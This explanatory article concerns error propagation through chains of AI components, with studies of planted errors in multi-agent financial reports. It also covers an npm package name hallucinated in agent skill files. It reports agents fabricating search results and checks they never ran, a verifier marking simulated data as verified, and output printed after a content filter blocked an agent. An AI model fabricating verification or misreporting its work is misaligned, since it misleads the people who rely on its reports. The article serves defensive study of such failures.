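# Trust chains: how people come to rely on machine output that other machines have passed on

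## What a trust chain is and how reliability is lost along it

A trust chain is a sequence in which a claim made by a machine passes through at least one other automated system before a person relies on it. Organisations create such chains when they build a large language model (a program that generates text) into larger software. For example, a search tool may send its results to the model, which sends its output to a checking program, which passes it on to a database or somebody's screen. Computer scientists worked on the theory of second-hand belief in the 1990s, before these systems existed, for networks in which one machine had to act on another's messages.

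*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. A staff member asks whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The system searches the policy documents and finds passages on spending thresholds for employees, but little about contractors. A language model drafts an answer from those passages. Suppose the draft answer is that the policy allows the exception. A verifier, a separate automated component, gives the draft a validation score. Routing software takes the draft and the score, and either holds the answer for a human reviewer or sends it to the staff member, who then approves the laptop.

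In the version that Xia and colleagues trace, the staff member receives a warning that the passages' coverage of contractor exceptions appears incomplete, along with a recommendation for human review. If the routing software instead accepted only a pass or a fail, and the draft passed narrowly, she would get the same answer without the warning. She could not tell it from an answer based on an explicit clause about contractors.

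### The parts of a chain

A link is one step in the chain, where a system passes a claim to another system or a person. The laptop chain has three links: model to verifier, verifier to routing software, and routing software to staff member. A handoff is the moment when one system's output becomes another's input. The verifier and the routing software are automated consumers, systems that take another system's output as input. Many automated consumers are agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine. The false claim at the start is often a hallucination, which is content that a language model produces without support in its sources or in fact. An outdated policy document could start the same chain.

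Verification means testing a claim against something other than the text that asserts it. A component called a "verifier" does this to the extent that it compares the draft with the policy passages, but not if it only rates how plausible the draft sounds. A verification gate is a check at a handoff, before the next system uses the claim.

A person who asks a chatbot a question and believes the reply may well be overrelying on it, but there is no chain, because no other system used the reply first. She knows which machine produced the claim and can ask it for a source, whereas a person at the end of a chain often does not know where the claim began or how many systems have handled it since. Steps inside a single request to a model do not make a chain either. A model that generates three candidate answers and returns one of them has not passed anything on until another component or a person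 uses the result.

### Damage to the claim and damage to its support

A handoff can change what a claim asserts. If a summarising program turns "employees may exceed the limit" into "staff may exceed the limit", the claim now covers contractors too. A handoff can also keep the wording but drop the information about how well the claim is supported. This information consists of the claim's support status (whether it has been confirmed, contradicted or not checked against evidence) and its provenance (the record of where it came from and what systems did to it on the way).

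Loss of support status is harder to notice than a change to the claim itself. Anyone who compares the text of the claim at the two ends of a chain will find a change, but will miss the loss of a "not checked" label if the claim has stayed the same.

Xia and colleagues break uncertainty information into five fields, which help to locate the damage:

- the signal itself, such as a score or a flag
- what the signal is about
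- what decision it serves
- where in the system it is available
- whose uncertainty it expresses, and who acts on it

A handoff can change some of these without changing the others. In the laptop example, a confidence signal inside the model becomes a value that the surrounding software can use, and later a warning to a human. The signal was about the quality of the draft, but the warning is about whether the decision can go ahead with information missing. The designers intended that change. An unintended change can do harm even if the signal arrives intact. For example, a component may receive a score that measures agreement between the draft and the retrieved passages, and treat it as the probability that the answer is right. Those two quantities may be far apart when the passages barely mention contractors.

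Thresholds also lose information. If the pass mark is 0.60, scores of 0.61 and 0.99 both become "pass". Xia and colleagues say that human governance cannot restore a signal lost at the interface between two components, because an auditor can see only what the system logged. Someone can still check the claim again from scratch, which takes as much work as a first check, but an answer that shows no sign of a problem gives them no reason to do so.

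### How errors compound

The simplest model of a chain supposes that each of d steps introduces an error with probability p, independently of the others, and that nothing later corrects it. One step is clean with probability 1 − p, and all d steps are clean with probability (1 − p)^d. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^d

With an error rate of 3% and five steps, 0.97^5 is 0.859, so the chance is 14%. The table gives some other values.

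| Error rate per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The steps in a real chain differ in reliability, and one multiplies their separate reliabilities to get that of the whole chain. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, Jøsang gives the example of an industrial process that works only if two subprocesses both produce correct results. Their expected reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, so that of the whole process is 0.1275, lower than either. Columbia University's *Transitive Trust* applies to network security the familiar rule that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. That rule suits cases where an attacker needs only one way in. Under random error, a chain is weaker than its weakest link because every other link adds its own chance of failure.

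The 14% chance of at least one error assumes that the five steps err independently. Without that assumption, the chance could rise only to 15%, if their errors never coincided, but it could fall to 3%, if all five went wrong on exactly the same occasions.

There is more reason to doubt the value of p. A developer may have measured it on clean, human-written inputs, but in the chain the component receives machine-written summaries that have lost some context. If the true error rate were 6% per step instead of the measured 3%, the chance of at least one error in five steps would be 27%. The formula also doesn't account for the number of errors or their severity. Once a false rule about contractors is in the system, later steps can base a budget line and an approval letter on it, which makes the consequences worse without changing the chance of at least one error.

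If a gate at the end of the five-step chain stops 80% of faulty outputs, the error rate falls from 14% to about 3%. Even without a gate, some errors drop out because no later step uses the faulty sentence, as can happen with a side remark. The formula doesn't give the share of errors that survive, but experimenters have measured it by planting errors in a financial report produced by four agents.

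### Why a second checker may add little

A second checker reduces errors only if it catches some that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and 100 errors go through both. The first checker misses 20. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses a fifth of those 20, and 4 errors get through. If the two checkers miss exactly the same errors, all 20 get through, and the second checker adds expense without stopping any more errors.

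Most pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the 4% expected if the misses were independent. Errors that two systems tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors, and they can arise without any shared defect. Suppose half of all errors are easy and neither checker misses them, while each checker independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but 16% of the hard errors get past both. That is 8% of all errors, twice the 4% expected from independent misses.

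Two checkers built on the same language model have much more in common than the same tasks being difficult for them. Even separate models may overlap, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

The useful measure of a second checker is therefore its miss rate on the errors that the first one let through. A checker that misses 20% of errors overall can miss anywhere from none to all of these. It is more likely to catch them if it uses a different method from the first. For example, if the first checker reads a piece of code, a second one that runs the code may catch what the first missed.

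Correlation between failures made the compounding figure look milder, because producers that fail together leave more outputs entirely free of errors. But it also makes checking less effective, because a checker that fails when the producer does passes the bad outputs.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued against designing computer systems on the assumption that if Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol, then Alice can trust Carol. They objected that if trust passes along automatically, Bob can add to the things Alice trusts without her consent, and sometimes without her awareness.

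*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob sends Alice to Carol, but Carol has given him such good service because she fancies him. Alice gets a worse deal, even though Bob was honest and his own trust in Carol was justified, because his evidence only showed how Carol treats him. Similarly, an AI component can have a good record with one kind of input, which the next user may mistake for a good record in general.

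Unlike trust, reliance passes along a chain. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* illustrates this with air travel. A passenger who relies on the pilot also relies on the ground crew, whether she knows it or not. Trust depends on what she believes, and she can trust someone who trusts a person she distrusts. The essay's ideal of trust is still transitive, since an equivalence relation is transitive by definition. Christianson starts from the risk instead and wants systems that require as little trust as possible. His approach seems more practical for chains of machines, because the person at the end rarely knows all the parties she would be trusting. The staff member with the laptop question relies on the search step, the model, the verifier and the routing software, but may have an opinion only about the assistant as a whole.

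Christianson also has a counterexample in which nobody betrays anyone's trust. He models "Alice trusts Bob about X" as the inference rule that if Alice believes Bob says X, then Alice believes X. Carol holds the back-up copy of Bob's encryption key and faces a fatal power-down while he is offline. She gives Alice a message for Bob that gives his key as a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, but if Alice therefore believed Carol, she would wrongly take the string for Bob's key. Bob's interpretation depends on an understanding with Carol that Alice lacks.

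Software can fail in a similar way. For example, one component outputs "valid" when a document has the right format, and the program it was written for uses the output that way. A program added later treats the same output as confirmation that the document's contents are true.

If trust should not pass along whole, how much of it should? Jøsang gives one answer in subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that rest on incomplete evidence. An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. When Alice hears Bob's opinion of a claim, the discounting rule works as follows:

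- Alice's belief in the claim = her belief in Bob × his belief in the claim
- Alice's disbelief in the claim = her belief in Bob × his disbelief in the claim
- Alice's uncertainty = whatever remains

In Jøsang's example, a judge hearing a witness has a belief of 0.9 in the witness's reliability, with 0.1 uncertainty, and the witness has the same belief and uncertainty about the statement. The judge's belief in the statement is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, with 0.19 uncertainty. If the statement passes through one more person, again with a belief of 0.9, the judge's belief falls to about 0.73 and uncertainty rises to 0.27, while disbelief is zero in both cases.

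That 0.73 equals the chance that three steps with a 10% error rate are all clean, but here the remaining 0.27 is belief that Alice has not committed either way, because doubt about a messenger is not evidence that the message is false. Jøsang gives the example of another witness, whom the judge actively distrusts, at 0.9. This witness's testimony leaves her totally uncertain about the statement, and she does not conclude the opposite. To get a single probability, Jøsang adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief in the claim. In the simplest case, where the claim is either true or false, that share is half, so the chain of three gives 0.73 + 0.135, or about 0.86.

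The loss looks larger when we convert opinions into evidence, as Jøsang's system allows. A belief of 0.9 with uncertainty of 0.1 corresponds to a record of 18 good outcomes and no bad ones, while a belief of 0.73 with uncertainty of 0.27 corresponds to a record of between five and six. By this measure, passing through two intermediaries with excellent records loses more than two thirds of the evidence.

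These numbers depend on a choice of rule. Jøsang concedes that belief discounting has no physical counterpart and is open to different interpretations, and his rule assumes that nobody appears twice in the chain. People may discount more steeply than he does. *The transitivity of trust*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about secrets among friends, suggests that someone who sees a 1% risk of a friend failing them sees more than the roughly 2% risk that compounding gives for a friend's friend, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. An automated consumer applies no discount unless a designer has built one in, so it takes the incoming text as input and in effect treats the 0.9 as a 1.

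### Circular reporting and automation bias

Several sources that agree normally justify more confidence than one. Jøsang uses a separate operation to combine independent opinions. It turns two opinions with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1 into one with a belief of about 0.95. If the second source copied the first, the belief should stay at 0.9. Circular reporting occurs when one source appears to be several because later sources copied it.

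In 2008 a student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. The *Independent*, the *Daily Telegraph* and other British newspapers repeated it, and it reached books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. A reader who checked Wikipedia against the newspapers would have found that they agreed. In such cases, a later editor may even cite one of the newspapers in the article as support for the original claim. Because the copies look like any other sources, a reader can detect the copying only by tracing where each one got the claim.

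The person at the end of a chain could stop an error that every machine passed on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, makes this less likely. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Experimenters have since looked for similar effects in physicians.

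The bias tends to get worse when an automated aid has a good record, because the longer it performs well, the less closely people watch it. Psychologists call this pattern learned carelessness. Adding a second person may not help much either, since both people can miss the same problems. In another study, teams noticed irregularities that automated devices had failed to detect no more often than people working alone did.

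## Planted errors in a four-agent financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how many errors survive to the end of a chain of four agents. They changed numbers in the first agent's output and looked for the wrong numbers in the finished report. Without checks, 60.7% of them were still there, compared with 16.2% when there was an automatic check at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their data only partly support this.

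### The agents and the planted errors

The chain turns a company's filings with the US securities regulator into a written analysis. The Researcher agent extracts exact figures from the filings, the Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, the Writer turns the results into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the text that the previous one produced, without the filings, source references or confidence scores.

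The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers from experts. Singh and Pawar dropped ten that produced no numbers they could change, leaving 140. A script then altered two or three numbers per question in the Researcher's output, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Most of the planted errors (270) were dollar amounts. The script logged every change, so the experimenters knew which figures were false.

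### One figure from extraction to approval

Singh and Pawar's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what a company makes and sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's output gives $71.2 billion.

The Analyst takes the wrong figure and calculates a rise of 8.3% from the previous year. Anyone could have checked the cost against one line of the filing, but to check the growth rate they would need both years' costs and would have to redo the division. On the example's numbers, the previous year's cost must have been about $65.7 billion, so the correct figure would have given a fall of 4%.

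The Writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. This adds a second unsupported claim, a cause for an increase that did not happen. A program that compares numbers with the filing would not find this claim.

The Reviewer approves the result as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Its job was to look for contradictions within the text, and there are none, because the Analyst calculated the growth rate from the wrong cost. A person who reads the report sees a consistent calculation that has passed a review, but the chain stopped being trustworthy at the first handoff, when the Analyst accepted the cost without comparing it with the filing.

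The Boeing case is probably an illustration rather than one of the 346 planted errors, because it changes 63.1 to 71.2, an increase of 12.8%, and the script changed dollar amounts by at least 15%.

Reviewer agents have failed in other chains too. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six frameworks for building teams of agents. In each, they put one outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some set-ups with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. The test was harsh because agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative.

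### Detection at each stage

In their first experiment, Singh and Pawar ran two checkers on each agent's text. One was a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o, which flagged suspicious claims while acting as a forensic auditor without access to the correct figures. The other was a numeric matcher that used no language model. It compared the numbers in the text with the expert answers, the supporting extracts and the Researcher's output from before any error was planted.

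| Text checked | Model judge | Numeric matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' ability to detect the planted errors fell most at the step from Researcher to Analyst, and the Reviewer's pass made little difference. In the final report, both checkers missed the same 82 planted errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to facts being turned into calculations and then into prose, which they think almost irreversibly destroys the means of checking them.

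Part of the decline may have a simpler cause, since a checker cannot find an error that is no longer in the text. Singh and Pawar do not report how many wrong numbers remained at each stage of this experiment, but they do for a later one with a different model. In that experiment, without checks, 92.2% of the planted numbers were still in the Analyst's text but only 65.9% were in the Writer's, presumably because a short narrative has no room for every figure. Some of the 82 errors they count as surviving undetected may therefore not have survived. However, the count of surviving errors seems to include only the planted number itself, so a report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would be counted as clean.

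In 30 of the 346 cases, both checkers missed an error at one stage, but at least one of them found it later.

A judge without the filings can only assess whether a figure looks plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's text to four more models, whose detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs still look plausible when raised by 15%. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for any of these models, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

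Models from different companies also missed many of the same errors. Google's gemini-2.5-flash missed 95 errors and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 23 in common. They had 45 in common, so a second opinion from another company's model was much less useful than the separate detection rates suggest.

### Survival with and without gates

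To compare checks, Singh and Pawar ran the whole chain on gemini-2.5-flash in three versions. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, which ran a numeric matcher once, after the Reviewer. The third had verification gates, which ran the same matcher after every agent. When a figure differed from the reference value by more than 2%, the gate added a note with a correction, which the next agent was instructed to use.

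| | No check | End check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates added about 0.9 seconds per report and raised one false alarm in 266 interventions. The gates' effect on whether planted errors survived is far too large to be due to chance.

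Quality was about half a point lower with the gates than with the end check. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not supply the right one, so the report was missing a figure. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's input, but have not tested this. The evaluator scored internal consistency without knowing the correct figures, so a fluent report built on a false cost figure could score well.

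The quality scores also look noisy. The version with an end check scored 0.28 higher than the one with no check, even though the end check could not change the report. The gated version scored 0.23 lower than the one with no check, so the gates could have lowered quality by anywhere from nothing to half a point.

Warning the next agent about a planted number often did not get it removed immediately. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted numbers, but 70.2% still appeared in the Analyst's text, so at least 45% appeared there despite being flagged. Perhaps the Analyst repeated the wrong figure next to the correction, and the Writer then left out the wrong figure.

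### Timing and method

Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% to timing alone, because both versions used the same matcher. But the versions also differed in what happened after they detected an error. A gate could pass a correction to the next agent, but no agent came after the end check, so it could only flag errors. It could hardly have reduced the number of errors in the report, however many it found. Its 2.3-point advantage over no check at all is probably due to chance.

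A fairer comparison would let the end check correct the figure or send the report back to the Analyst. That check might have done well. In the first experiment, the matcher caught 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, while the three gates together caught 76.9% in the later experiment. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the matcher's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the information needed for a check no longer exists by the end.

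The choice of checker affected how many errors were found about as much as when the check took place. On the Researcher's text, the matcher's detection rate was 20 percentage points higher than the judge's, while the judge's rate fell by 21 points over the whole chain. The matcher did almost as well on the final report as the judge did on the raw figures.

The matcher also had the reference values, which a company that needs a Researcher agent would not have. In ordinary use, a gate would have to find the right line in the filing, and could pick the wrong year or misread a figure in thousands as one in millions. It would also face changes below 5%, which Singh and Pawar did not test and expect the gates to catch less often. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

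There is still a good argument for checking early. If a gate corrects Boeing's cost before the Analyst starts, the growth rate comes out right and the Writer has no increase to explain. If the error is caught only at the end, someone has to correct the cost, recalculate the rate and delete the supply chain story. Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of contaminated output that built up before a correction, and found 1.0 when the correction came at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. This count rises almost by definition when a correction comes later, but it gives an idea of how much work there is to redo.

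### Why three gates did little better than one

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next change depends only on the current state and not on how the error got there. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. At each of the three handoffs it escapes the gate with some probability, and the chance of escaping all three is the product:

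P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model predicts that about 37 of the 346 errors would get past every gate, but 80 (23.1%) did. The first gate caught 261 errors, and the other two together caught five more.

Multiplying the escape rates assumes the gates' misses are independent. If they were, the second and third gates would have caught about 57% of the 85 errors the first one missed, but they caught only 6%. All three gates ran the same program against the same reference values, so an error the first could not detect was likely to get past the others too. Singh and Pawar cite format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", as one cause of misses.

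*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a formula for this kind of overlap. If a checker catches a fraction q of errors, but with probability ρ shares the cause of the failure with the system it checks, its effective catch rate is q(1 − ρ). The paper uses the formula for a model and its checker, but it also works for a second gate behind a first. For the catch rate to fall from 57% to 6%, ρ has to be about 0.9.

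Singh and Pawar compare the predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the report, and attribute the difference to errors that the gates missed because of reformatting. But the escape rates already include those errors. The two percentages also measure different things, because some errors that no gate caught dropped out before the report, and some that a gate caught stayed in.

The third escape rate, 89.3%, also overstates how hard errors were to catch in the narrative. It covers all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% of them were still in the Writer's text when the third gate ran. That gate caught 10.7% of the original total, which is about 43% of those that were left. The same calculation gives 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. Errors did become harder to catch in the narrative, but the rate doesn't support Singh and Pawar's reading that nearly 90% of errors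 are beyond recovery once they are part of one. Their advice to put resources into the first gate and skip the third still seems sensible if the gates are identical. A third gate that worked differently, for example by checking the Writer's explanations against the filing, might well be worth adding.

### A chain in which errors became fewer

Another experiment seems to show hallucination decreasing along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. They ran 250 chains of each length and scored every agent's answer. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

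Each of these agents received the original question and all the earlier answers. If an earlier answer looked wrong, an agent could answer the question again from what it had learned in training. The Analyst in the financial chain had only the Researcher's text, and its task was to calculate with the figures, not to improve them. A model is also more likely to be right about how photosynthesis works than about what Boeing spent in a given year.

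The two papers also measure errors differently. Singh and Pawar followed particular false numbers. Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, combining its similarity to a list of verified facts with a language model's judgement of whether it has support. A score of 0.272 therefore does not mean that 27% of the claims were false. A true statement missing from the list can raise the score, and the score may fall when a later agent deletes that statement.

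As the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked passed from one agent to the next, the agents corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%. They left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, they spoiled or removed a claim that had been true. A single agent scored higher on factual accuracy than the chain of three, with 0.792.

Another problem is that the fall in the score could come from the change of model rather than from revision. GPT-5.3's average score over all runs equals the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's equals the third agents', so GPT-5.3 appears to have gone first in every standard run and Llama last. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, well below its average of 0.418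 in first place, so revision probably did help. The order of the models mattered too, since chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271.

Jamshidi and colleagues planned runs in which they would insert false claims into early answers and record whether later agents kept, corrected or amplified them. Their paper gives no results for these runs, which would have allowed a more direct comparison with the financial chain.

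The findings of the two papers are compatible. Even the financial chain without checks lost 39% of its planted numbers, and the revising agents still passed on a fair share of false claims. What an agent can see seems to make a large difference, but giving every agent everything has a drawback, because models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows. In a bookkeeping task that Anchan and Sen ran with one model, a chain of agents that each did five steps and passed on a summary beat a single agent that kept the whole history, whether the task ran to 20, 50 or 100 steps.

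### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors are easy to count but may not resemble the ones agents make. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced naturally occurring errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and every point where an agent reused it.

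The errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so planting errors after the first agent is realistic in that respect. The false belief was then reused a median of five times, with a range of two to eight, before the failure became visible.

The kinds of error were less like the planted ones. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out. Misread or overlooked observations accounted for 11%. A numeric matcher at the first handoff would catch few of the wrong decisions, because a plan has no reference value to compare it with.

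In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same belief.

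Wang and colleagues also found final answers that no agent had written. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software around the agents then printed an answer anyway. A reader would have had no reason to doubt that the answer came from the agents' research.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators. They compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The step where Claude placed the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of them. Where the two differed, Claude's step was usually earlier, as expected, since it was looking for the first error. The study also cannot show how often agents correct their errors, because every run in the sample had failed.

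### Older and newer models

The financial chain ran on two small models, gpt-4o-mini (2024) in the first experiment and gemini-2.5-flash (2025) in the comparison of gates. Jamshidi and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.3 alongside two older models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Wang and colleagues name the agent systems in their sample, such as Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, but not the models those systems ran on. No one appears to have published a rerun of the financial experiment on newer models.

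Newer models would probably change some of the results more than others. Singh and Pawar call the limit on a judge's detection structural, but detection ranged from 51% to 87% across their five models, so better models help up to a point. They project that even the best of the five would find only 60–65% of the errors in the final report, but nobody has measured this. Agents that follow instructions more closely should leave fewer gaps where a gate has removed a number. The matcher contains no model, so its catch rate depends mainly on the reference values and on how the agents write their numbers.

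### Where to put a gate

Singh and Pawar recommend a gate just before any step that makes a claim harder to check. In the Boeing example, this is the handoff to the Analyst. They also recommend checking a claim before an agent stores it in shared memory, because every later agent may read it there. If several agents work in parallel, the gate belongs where another agent combines their results.

A gate at such a point has to test the evidence behind the agents' votes, not just count them. Kurni (2026) warns in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents may all have received the same wrong search result, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake.

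*VReAct* (2026), which describes a design for agents that don't control their own checkers, uses "gate" only for a fixed rule in program code and "judge" for a model that answers a question no such rule can settle. A gate gives the same verdict every time, but it passes any error its rule does not cover. The numeric matcher would stop the $71.2 billion figure but pass the claim about supply chain disruptions.

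Xie and colleagues built a checking layer that combines the two. It splits every message between agents into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, the layer passes it on. If it contradicts them, the layer returns it to the agent that made it, along with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses how the layer handles the remaining claims. It can pass them on labelled as uncertain, look for outside evidence on all of them, or look for evidence only on claims from agents that summarise or decide, whose errors would spread furthest. In tests with planted false claims, the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

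## An invented software package spread by agent instruction files

Anyone can register an invented software package name and decide what people get when they install it, whereas nobody could edit Boeing's filing to match the wrong figures in the financial chain. In January 2026 a security researcher registered one such name, react-codeshift. By then it had spread through instruction files for AI agents to 237 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

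### Registries, installers and skill files

A package is a bundle of code for other programmers to reuse. They publish packages in a registry, a public catalogue that links each name to the files its owner uploaded. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

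An installer fetches a package by name. `npm install` adds a package to a project, while `npx` runs a package straight away, first downloading it from the registry if it isn't already on the user's machine. Whoever owns the package's name can therefore run code on that machine and read any passwords or access keys that the user's programs can read.

A skill file gives an agent instructions for one kind of task. Adobe, for example, publishes one for moving an application to a newer version of Adobe's design components, and it includes the commands to run. According to tldraw's *Migration skill*, a user installs a skill by hand by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The file reads like documentation, but an agent may execute the commands in it.

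### From one commit to 237 repositories

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the name to a single commit (a saved set of changes) of 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 skill files to the wshobson/agents repository. Eriksen says a language model generated the files, and he saw no sign that a person had reviewed them.

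At least two of the files told agents to run `npx react-codeshift` to update code that uses React, a library for building user interfaces. No such package existed. Two real packages had similar names: jscodeshift, which runs scripts that rewrite code, and react-codemod, a collection of such scripts for React. Eriksen thinks the model, which he does not identify, merged the two names. The command supports this, because one of the scripts named in it, rename-unsafe-lifecycles, does exist in react-codemod.

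This was the first link, from the model to the skill file, and the missing check was easy. Anyone who ran the command before January would have received a "not found" error from npm.

The skill file then spread through copies. About 100 of the repositories were forks, complete copies of the original, that kept the file in the same place. One user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone translated it into Japanese, and someone else replaced `npx` with `bunx`, the equivalent command in another installer. Even the people who changed the text apparently didn't find out that the package didn't exist. A programmer who searched GitHub for the package's name would have found hundreds of files that used it, nearly all copied from one source.

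### From the skill file to the approval prompt

An agent that loads the skill takes the command from the file and passes it to npx. The agent could look up the package's page first, but it has no particular reason to doubt an instruction from its own user's files. npx checks only whether the registry has a package of that name. The registry had none until 14 January 2026, so the command failed with an error. On that day Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, which the command could then fetch.

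The last link in the chain is the person who approves the installation. When a package is missing from the machine, npx prints its name and the question "Ok to proceed?". Eriksen points out in *npx Confusion* that the prompt does not show who published the package or when. The person sees a plausible name that fits the task, and would have to open the package's registry page to find any evidence against it. Because the screen shows no such evidence to overlook, approving the package is not quite automation bias.

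According to npm's manual (2026), the prompt is meant to prevent problems from mistyped names. It offers little help with react-codeshift, because the name matches the instruction exactly. npx also skips the prompt and assumes the answer is yes if it is running without an interactive terminal, as agents often do, or detects an automated build system. The agent's own request for permission may then be the only question a person sees, unless the user has switched it off.

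### How strong the evidence is

Aikido sells tools against this kind of attack, so it benefits from an alarming story, but other people can look up the commit and the copies, and later records fit its account. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an audit from February 2026, shows a listed copy of one of the two skills calling jscodeshift instead of the invented package, so somebody seems to have corrected it. The new command downloads a script from GitHub and runs it, which Snyk flagged as a separate risk. A correction to the original reaches a fork only when the fork's owner brings it in.

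Eriksen writes that the name reached no major or highly rated repositories, which may be true of the copies, but the original was popular. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated audit from February, gives it 20,990 stars (users' bookmarks) and 2,347 forks, and suggests that such high numbers may be fake. Some of those forks may have been made before the October commit or after the correction, so they do not show that the count of 237 is too low.

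The weakest part of the account is the claim that agents were trying to run the package. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the 74 to security scanners and to mirrors, which are servers that copy the registry. He attributes the other 12 to agents, because downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero after the first day. But npm counts every successful download, including those by build servers and robots, as it explained in *numeric precision matters*. The 12 could include downloads by people who typed the command themselves, other researchers, or late scanners. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen treats a total below about 100 as probable noise, and the downloads over these six days add up to 86.

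The count could also be too low. If npx has already stored the package on a machine, running it again adds no download. Attempts before 14 January failed, so they weren't counted. Something seems to have kept fetching the package, but the figures don't show that it was an agent. Eriksen reports no harm to anyone.

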